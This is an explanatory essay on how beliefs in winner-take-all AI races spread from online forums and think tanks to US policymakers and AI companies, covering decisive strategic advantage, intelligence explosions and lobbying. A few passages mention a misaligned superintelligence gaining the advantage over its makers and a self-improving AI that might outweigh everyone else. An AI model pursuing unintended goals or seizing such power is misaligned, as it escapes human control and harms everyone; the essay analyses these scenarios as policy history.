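# How beliefs about winner-take-all AI outcomes spread among investors, policymakers and the public

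## What does it mean to say that one winner will take everything in AI?

Winner-take-all beliefs about artificial intelligence are beliefs that whoever builds the most capable systems first will gain lasting dominance in a market or in world politics. People who build AI hold these beliefs, as do some investors, government officials and members of the online forums where much of the early discussion of advanced AI took place. The beliefs often come with a race narrative, which presents AI development as a contest with a finish line, usually between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how firmly established the narrative is in the United States.

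Trump's remark does not specify what the winner would get. Someone who agrees with it may be thinking of company profits, military domination or national standing, and evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for the others.

### Profit, domination and leadership

Some founders and investors expect AI to become a winner-take-all market, in which one firm, or very few, ends up with nearly all the profit. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, told prospective investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (reported by TechCrunch and quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues' *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). That is a prediction about capability, and a lead in capability does not guarantee profit. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial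 Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay co-written by a former US national security adviser, describes one possible future in which AI far surpasses people but rivals soon copy each breakthrough. In that future, investors see profits vanish, and firms with better business models may do better than firms with better AI models.

The domination claim, which is much stronger, is that one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026). Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how strong everyone else is. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology good enough to dominate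 the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also notes that dominating the world may be far harder than threatening to destroy it.

Bostrom's definition describes a capacity, which its holder may choose not to use. For example, in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of a reading group on LessWrong, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world just after the Second World War by dropping atomic bombs on Soviet cities, and thankfully did not. Another doubted that the United States ever had this capacity, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Both accepted that the United States had not bombed the Soviet Union, and disagreed only about whether it could have dominated the world by doing so.

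The leadership claim, that one country must "lead", is a recommendation, whereas the other two claims are predictions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a typical version of it, arguing that the United States and its allies need to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's because AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power. A person can accept this without expecting anyone to dominate the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described the dominant view in US politics at the time as a wish to preserve a general technological lead over China, and argued that this need not include a race to superintelligence. It is also unclear which lead counts, because a country could be ahead in one race and behind in others. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists five separate races with China, including those to invent, to put AI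 to work in the economy and to shape the technology other countries use.

In practice, these claims tend to appear together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opens *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) by forecasting a "decisive economic and military advantage" and two sentences later says the survival of the free world is at stake. By then, a reader who finds the economics plausible has also accepted a military forecast and a national duty. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that Washington's strategy mixes the same claims by assuming that the first country across the finish line will win a permanent advantage and that maximum acceleration is therefore the only rational course.

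### The premises behind the strong claim

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the case for racing and identifies four assumptions behind it.

The first is that someone can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something similarly powerful. AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions differ in how much ability they require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field and to act independently over long periods, while Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Some people who disagree about when AGI will arrive are therefore disagreeing about what the term means.

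The second assumption is that if only one actor controls AGI, that actor gains a decisive strategic advantage. The argument usually starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, which then help build theirs. As an AI system takes over part of the work of writing code and running experiments, the laboratory produces a better system sooner, and that system takes over more of the work. If each generation speeds up research by more than the next improvement has become harder to find, progress accelerates, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, the gains tail off. An intelligence explosion could carry AI quickly from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work.

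A small lead matters more when AI progress is faster. When progress is slow, a company six months behind offers a slightly worse product. During an intelligence explosion, the same six months might separate a human-level system from one far beyond it. Amadori and colleagues report that believers commonly expect the gap would then keep growing until nobody could close it.

A large lead in AI still has to become power over other states. Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for that. The military gain must be sudden, since a gradual gain would give rivals time to build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still credibly threaten to destroy its opponent's cities has not been dominated. The winner must also remain in charge of its own AI, a condition that is easy to miss because it is only implied by the word "controls".

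Third, national security and prosperity must depend on which actor gets the advantage. The common fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent and worldwide. Fourth, some other actor must already be racing or be likely to start, because without such a rival there is much less reason to hurry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small set of payoffs for two rivals to show what follows from the four assumptions. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

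| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

Racing leaves a state better off whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, 2 rather than 0 if the rival races), yet two states that both race end up worse off than two that both hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The 4 stands for the decisive advantage that a lone racer expects to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this advantage is so likely and lower the 4 to 3, which makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint. But a state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. On these numbers, a government can lose most of its belief in a decisive advantage and still feel pressure to race if it is convinced that its rival is racing.

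### What is left when a premise goes

Plenty of people who talk about winning hold something weaker than the full chain.

Some doubt the first premise. Sullivan and Feldman describe a future of "bounded and jagged" AI, which excels at tasks such as mathematics or coding, struggles with judgement, and runs into limits for a while. Leading would still be worth something, but it would depend more on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use. Enormous bets on frontier AI would be harder to justify.

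Others accept that AI will be extremely powerful but reject the second premise. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, and would rather talk about winning "the AI future" than winning a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count the competition he describes as a race. They argue that a race needs a defined end state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race in this sense, and that it is unclear what the end state could be without a decisive advantage.

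Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, takes an in-between position with what he calls a decisive economic advantage. A country with a modest lead uses its AI widely, learns from that use, earns more, and spends the income on more computing hardware, until a follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. Recursive self-improvement is one route to this outcome, but the model does not require it. The model also does not include a military victory. In some of Sytsma's simulations early leads compound, and in others they fade as technology spreads. I hesitate to call this a weaker version of the claim without qualification, since an economy that far ahead could presumably buy a great deal of military power later.

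Some people reject the third premise, that it matters who wins. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a decisive advantage as possible and allows that the United States might try for one. But it assumes that superintelligence would be about as bad if it were built first in China as in America, because either system would probably be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its makers never intended. Both countries would then lose, because the AI would hold the advantage.

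If the fourth premise is false, the United States is the only country at the frontier and must decide how to use its lead. Sullivan and Feldman doubt that this situation would last, because China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

The market claim requires only a lasting lead and customers who will pay for it. It doesn't depend on rival states or nuclear deterrence, so a fund manager and a defence official can both say that the winner takes all while agreeing on little else.

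### How to tell whether a belief has travelled

If two groups use the same words for different beliefs, the shared wording is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, warned against crediting a writer with a view because of "some chance similarity of terminology". Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, went further and concluded that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That may be too strict for events this recent, where the posts are dated and most of the people involved can still answer questions, but it is a good reason to be careful about claiming proof.

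"Race", "lead" and "winner" are ordinary words in business and military planning, so two people can arrive at them separately or pick them up from the same news story. "Decisive strategic advantage" is rarer, which makes it better evidence of where a writer got the idea, but it can still mislead. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a forum post condensing Aschenbrenner's essays, says superintelligence would confer "a decisive strategic advantage militarily". The opening lines of Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* use "economic and military" instead of "strategic". Anyone working from the summary could mistake the summariser's wording for Aschenbrenner's.

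Mistakes can be better evidence of where a speaker found an idea than correct quotations. Scholars who compare manuscripts look for shared copying errors, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Wang's letter describes a decisive strategic advantage as a technology, whereas Bostrom wrote of a level of "technological and other advantages". If Wang's version began to appear in speeches, the speakers would more likely have taken it from his letter, or a text like it, than from Bostrom's book.

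Sytsma cites Kokotajlo's LessWrong post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), so at least one forum argument reached a RAND report. He cites it once for Kokotajlo's own view and once for the sceptics' case, which Kokotajlo had paraphrased before answering it. A citation count would record both as signs of influence without showing that they refer to opposing views.

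Testimony is more direct evidence. LessWrong forum members almost certainly read Bostrom's chapter in the year it came out, since one member of the forum's reading group gave the definition with its page number. Wang reports that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he had learned the term. Both accounts are good evidence that people encountered the idea, but they don't show that it persuaded them, because members of the reading group argued with the text and Wang rejects it.

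Job changes and funding show that there was a channel through which beliefs could spread. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before he wrote essays that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe as reportedly influential in US policy circles. RAND discloses that gifts from several philanthropic funders helped pay for Sytsma's report, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. Even if they have none, funding can affect which questions researchers have time to ask. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the job or the funding shaped people's views, because employers hire people who already agree with them and funders look for researchers who already share their interests.

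The most useful evidence of where someone got the belief is a record of what they thought beforehand. The case would be about as clear as possible if an official dismissed the idea of a decisive prize, then read an essay or hired an adviser, and afterwards argued for the idea and named that source. An official who had been saying the same thing for years before meeting anyone from an AI company did not get the belief from the company, although the company may have supplied new reasons for it.

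## How did the idea get from online forums to government advisers?

The belief that whoever wins the AI race will gain a decisive advantage reached Washington by at least two routes. One went from online forums, through an Oxford research institute and a wealthy foundation, to think tanks and the White House. The other went through the Pentagon, its contractors and a commission that Congress set up, and much of its urgency came from what Russia and China said about AI in 2017. Some of the same people were involved in both, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed.

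### Good's argument and what it left open

The idea's path through online forums starts with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine would set off recursive self-improvement, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

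The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's guess that someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Good was writing about humanity as a whole, and he left open who would own the first machine and how far behind the second would be.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on pulling ahead

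Those questions came up on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a post announcing the launch, lists Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later started LessWrong, among the contributors. The online discussion and the institute therefore shared members from the beginning.

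In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog to argue about whether one AI project could leave everyone else behind. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are very good at improving one another. UberTool sells little and keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

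Hanson thought something close to the experiment had already happened. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built software and hardware tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

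Yudkowsky answered that if a team produces 1% of the progress it relies on and then becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. The other 99% still comes from chipmakers and outside researchers, whose work helps its rivals just as much. To pull away, a project has to do most of the work itself, and Yudkowsky expected AI to make that possible.

Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as competitors depend less on outsiders. He illustrated this with a scenario he did not expect to happen, in which one project gets digital copies of human researchers working a day before its rivals do. If the copies think 10,000 times as fast as people, they do more than a year's thinking in the first hour. If they use that year to become ten times faster, they do more than eleven years' thinking in the next hour.

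Hanson called this scenario a "total tech war" and worried about the effect of talking this way, because he thought such wars were self-fulfilling. If a substantial group believes that everything is at stake, he argued, it stops sharing and starts racing, and others may have to do the same. Yudkowsky, who preferred the phrase "winner take all", replied that this depends on the technology. With some technologies, nobody pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. Others let one competitor dominate only if rivals don't share, so beliefs about what rivals will do can decide the outcome. He thought AI was a third kind, where somebody gets the chance to dominate however much everyone shares.

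I think this disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson is the most important in the debate. Yudkowsky's view implies that people who spread the winner-take-all belief were describing a contest that would exist anyway, while Hanson's implies that they could help to start it.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise a company on the verge of such a breakthrough. US officials began to worry publicly about an AI race with China nine years later.

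Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. It is hard to call either man the winner because there were twenty fewer votes in the second count, but the traders had not come round to the case for first-mover dominance after hearing it from its best-known advocate.

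### From Bostrom's readers to a funder

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument an academic form in 2014. Its readers included LessWrong's reading group and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* describes technology races as "winner-take-all" and suggests that the prize for AI may be large enough to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. It presents this as a problem because a team can improve its chances of winning by relaxing its safety precautions. Many people in this community therefore wanted less racing because they believed the prize was huge.

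Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, became the main source of money. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its funds. The foundation has unusually direct links to the forum debate. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser asked for a written summary of the debate, according to Dai's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discuss their research institute's plans with Holden Karnofsky, later the foundation's chief executive. Muehlhauser went on to lead the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance.

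These links do not show that the foundation paid for a conclusion, since it also set aside money for Hanson, the leading sceptic of the idea that one project would take over. A budget Open Philanthropy published for 2016 to 2019 includes about $230,000 for pay and benefits for him and his staff.

### From the think tanks into government

In 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Open Philanthropy had given it $55 million before the launch and added $42 million in 2021, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at FHI and worked at IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. He moved to the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and then became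 head of RAND.

Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan made a similar move. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) lists them among the people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Buchanan had become the White House special adviser on AI when he spoke at the event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic.

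The best account of how these people worked is WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025). Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, recalled a breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The plan became the export controls of October 2022. Estevez told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", though they were moving in the same direction. WIRED found that the group disagreed mainly about how to constrain China, and hardly at all about whether to do it. It also noted that scholars who join a government rarely see their ideas put into action so quickly.

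Open Philanthropy kept funding the network after that, giving RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023 to spend on AI and biosecurity work at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) records another $2.5 million grant, which Muehlhauser recommended, on the same terms. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that strict rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

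The foundation also helped put younger people into government. It effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023 each of the three senators leading AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursues no policy goals and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it expected no particular worldview. Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it had such reach partly because Washington had too few staff who understood AI.

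All this is strong evidence that people from the forums' wider circle reached government, but weaker evidence that they brought a belief in a decisive prize with them. Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 complained that the network talked too much about human extinction. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had sent about forty congressional staffers a plan to license advanced AI. The plan would have put new limits on American companies, so someone who cared only about beating China would be unlikely to promote it.

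Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. It calls the last two "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage", forum terms that people are unlikely to arrive at independently. But Transformer does not name an official who used either term. It also has a stake in the debate, because Open Philanthropy is its main funder and the article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longstanding critic of the race narrative.

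By 2025, scholars of international security were also studying the question. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with RAND, includes papers on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance and whether the race itself is the greater danger.

### The defence route

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Two months earlier, China's State Council had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed the plan at once. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race. By 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was warning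 of China's ambitions as he urged technology companies to work with the military.

By then Congress had set up the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared to compete with China, and called for much more Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which continued the commission's work.

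Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, chose that organisation's summit for a major speech on technology in September 2022 (Steinfeld, 2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Sullivan's aim of securing "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. A planner can want such a lead without believing in an intelligence explosion. Defence ministries have wanted large leads in aircraft, submarines and code-breaking without being persuaded by online forums such as LessWrong.

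AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* describes how the idea of a race went from an occasional talking point to a position shared by government, the military and technology companies. Joint initiatives helped entrench this position, and so did its usefulness in arguing against regulation.

### How much each route explains

The defence route explains the timing better. American fear of losing to China in AI was already visible in 2017, two years before CSET opened. The goal of staying ahead in chips was older still. WIRED reports that US officials had for years tried to keep China one or two generations behind. The United States would almost certainly have wanted to lead China in AI even if Matheny had never worked at FHI.

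The spread of ideas from online forums better explains why some officials came to care about AGI in particular. A general wish for military superiority doesn't explain why they would single out AGI, or expect one country's lead to become permanent soon after AGI arrives. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave reasons for both, and people who knew their work well were in the White House when ChatGPT made those arguments seem urgent.

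Even so, the routes are hard to separate. Matheny worked for both Schmidt's commission and CSET, after earlier work in intelligence research and at FHI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Schmidt and Open Philanthropy were using "the same playbook" of funding people in influential posts. An official who heard about Chinese AI from both networks might not remember which one first made winning the AI race sound decisive.

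Amadori and colleagues quote a January 2025 Axios report that senior Biden officials had been "unusually blunt in private" about China and had weighed every move to stop it "from beating us to the AI punch". The officials clearly thought that being first mattered a great deal, but the quotation does not show whether they expected a winner to dominate the world or merely wanted to stay ahead.

### What "Situational Awareness" argued, and who read it

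Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, when both routes were already well established. The series argues that the United States needs a healthy lead. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a year or two to be decisive in war once an intelligence explosion begins, but he also expects that period to be dangerous. A country with a two-year lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, which a lead of only two months would not allow. He also argues that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

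Effective altruists usually warned that racing would make developers careless, whereas Aschenbrenner presents a big enough lead as what allows a developer to be careful. His argument gives readers who worry about AI safety a reason to favor going faster. But it works only if trying to get ahead widens the lead. If China also speeds up in response, the United States could spend a great deal and still end up with a two-month lead, in a more hostile race. Hanson had warned of much the same thing in 2008.

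Aschenbrenner's essays were popular, but the evidence that they changed policy is weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that they were "reportedly" influential, and Transformer calls them widely read without naming an official who read them. Ivanka Trump recommended them publicly in September 2024, but she held no government post at the time. Researchers also read them. Rendall and colleagues, for example, cite Aschenbrenner alongside Bostrom for the claim that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund based on his forecasts.

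Sullivan's speech and the first chip controls came more than a year and a half before Aschenbrenner's essays, so the essays cannot have inspired either. They could have influenced what came later. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier, which makes it tempting to infer that he influenced the recommendation.

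But the Manhattan Project is the first comparison many people think of. Yudkowsky used it in the 2008 debate. According to Transformer, the *New Yorker* has reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir. An earlier draft of the recommendation, or a commissioner's account of where it came from, would be much better evidence than the shared phrase.

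### Warnings from the same community

Some of the earliest critics of the race narrative came from the same research community that had spread the idea of a decisive prize. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that both an AI race and talk of one could do harm, because developers might cut corners on safety and governance and the risk of conflict might grow. It discussed what researchers could do about this and how they might describe AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation. The paper was finished by November 2017, four months after China published its plan.

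Both authors ran research centres at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *Best Paper Award* reports that the paper won a prize sponsored by the Partnership on AI, whose members include the world's leading AI companies. Some of those companies were soon using the rhetoric the paper had warned about. Other writers at Cambridge were still making the case in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a new collection of essays that year argued that the arms race framing can be self-fulfilling.

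On the day the Review Commission published its report, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report's 793 pages and 344 endnotes for evidence of this and described the results in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), which he also posted on LessWrong. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found basic mistakes, including references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a definition of AGI that required it both to match people and to surpass the best of them.

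The mistakes show that the commission was careless about AI, but it could still have been right about China. Lovely argued that a commission proposing a wartime effort should have had evidence that China was racing, though he did not claim that it wasn't. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

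Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, replied to Lovely by asking people who wanted to race what the United States would do after it won. If it got AGI a year or two before China, China would know that AGI was possible and would have every reason to build or steal its own. To keep its lead, the United States might have to sabotage or bomb Chinese laboratories, and Gwern doubted that anyone had decided to do either. Without such a plan, the winner would have a year of fast growth and then face a rival with the same technology. Gwern thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project.

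## What do AI companies say about winning, and what do they gain by saying it?

In 2017, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, according to the *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Company leaders have repeated the warning many times since, usually while arguing for policies that they say would help America win and that would also help their own company. They rarely say that their company must win.

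### Contracts, copyright and power stations

Palantir and Scale AI sell to the Pentagon, so their warnings about rival countries can easily lead to requests for funding. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. He said the country that put new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. Both companies were pushing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period.

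The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code led to a letter with a five-point plan. If the army that adopts software fastest wins, as Wang argued to the subcommittee, the government should keep buying software no matter who has the best model. This argument does not require AGI, or even a lasting lead.

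OpenAI asked for much more in March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. Its submission, which Lehane (2025) signed as vice president of global affairs, ties each main request to China and mentions the country more than 30 times by Transformer's count.

| What OpenAI asked for | The reason involving China |
|---|---|
| Exempt companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on frontier model security | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
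| Protect the use of copyrighted work for training | Chinese developers will probably use the same material whatever the law says |
| Keep advanced chips from China, but remove caps on computing power for friendly countries | More of the world would build on American technology |
| Support data centres with loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees | Investment would otherwise go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
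| Approve AI tools for government faster and pay for custom national security models | China has ambitious plans for AI in its administration and armed forces |

Lehane's boldest argument is about copyright. He writes that if Chinese developers have unrestricted data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Yet he also thinks Chinese developers probably have all the same data already, and he rates R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released, as no better than several American models. Losing access to data could hurt American companies, but he gives no evidence that it would end the race. Newspapers and authors were also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gave it a reason to want this protection regardless of China.

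Lehane comes closest to defining victory with the phrase "winning diffusion", which means getting as much of the world as possible to build on democratic infrastructure. In practice, much of that infrastructure would be American, and some of it would be OpenAI's. This is a reasonable commercial goal, but there is no point at which it would be achieved.

A second submission, OpenAI (2025), took the same approach to electricity that October. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and OpenAI warned that limited power threatened America's advantage. This argument is better than the one about copyright because anyone can check the figures and data centres plainly need power, though OpenAI would need that power even if China had no AI industry.

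### Amodei's entente and his case for chip controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further in explaining why an early lead might last. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot). *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, notes that the chip restrictions had already started and says the new parts are the carrot and the idea of later using AI to defeat censorship in autocracies.

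The physicist Max Tegmark soon criticised the strategy on LessWrong. He reported that it was gaining support among national security officials, technologists and people working on AI safety. The strategy appeals to national security officials because it promises military superiority, and to technologists because it gives them a reason to build quickly. It appeals to people worried about safety because it would leave the developers they distrust most with fewer chips.

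Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides (quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). He did not expect that balance to last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and might take a commanding lead. If China couldn't get the chips, the United States and its allies would be alone in the lead, at least for a while. AI that helps build better AI might then turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media).

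This argument contains most of the steps in the case for a decisive strategic advantage, and Amodei calls the last step a possibility. He is much less cautious about policy, writing that well-enforced export controls are "the only thing" that can prevent China from getting the chips. 404 Media objected that there are other choices besides an American-run AI future and a Chinese-run one. An agreement between the two countries would be another option, but readers who accept Amodei's two scenarios as the only ones will not think of it.

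Anthropic and OpenAI described different dangers when they wrote to the White House about DeepSeek. The Decoder reported that OpenAI warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to compromise critical infrastructure. Anthropic was more concerned that R1 would give people information about biological weapons, a danger that could exist even if China's government were not trying to win anything.

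### Zuckerberg's two-month lead

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history. Rivals copy innovations within months, he writes, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He wants the government to keep the chip controls, make it quicker to build data centres and power plants, and loosen the rules on training data. He also wants to protect distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. He warns that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

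Zuckerberg suggests that laboratories share unfinished models with the government so that officials can start repairing vulnerable computer systems before the models are released. He also accepts that taking more time could be safer if America's lead grew beyond a few months. But he thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than any particular danger that comes up.

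If a Chinese laboratory can catch up within months by copying, an American one that lost its lead because of a safety review could do the same. It would lose sales and perhaps some prestige from a month's delay, but Zuckerberg does not explain why it would lose more than that. He also encourages distillation, which is odd if two months matter so much, because distillation helps followers catch up, including Chinese ones.

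Zuckerberg gives a better reason for worry elsewhere in the essay, where he imagines a self-improving AI that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. Its owner, or the AI itself, might then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies committed to giving people more power build enough computing capacity to keep up, while reserving most of it for ordinary users. His argument therefore favors Meta building quickly whether leads are short or one might become permanent.

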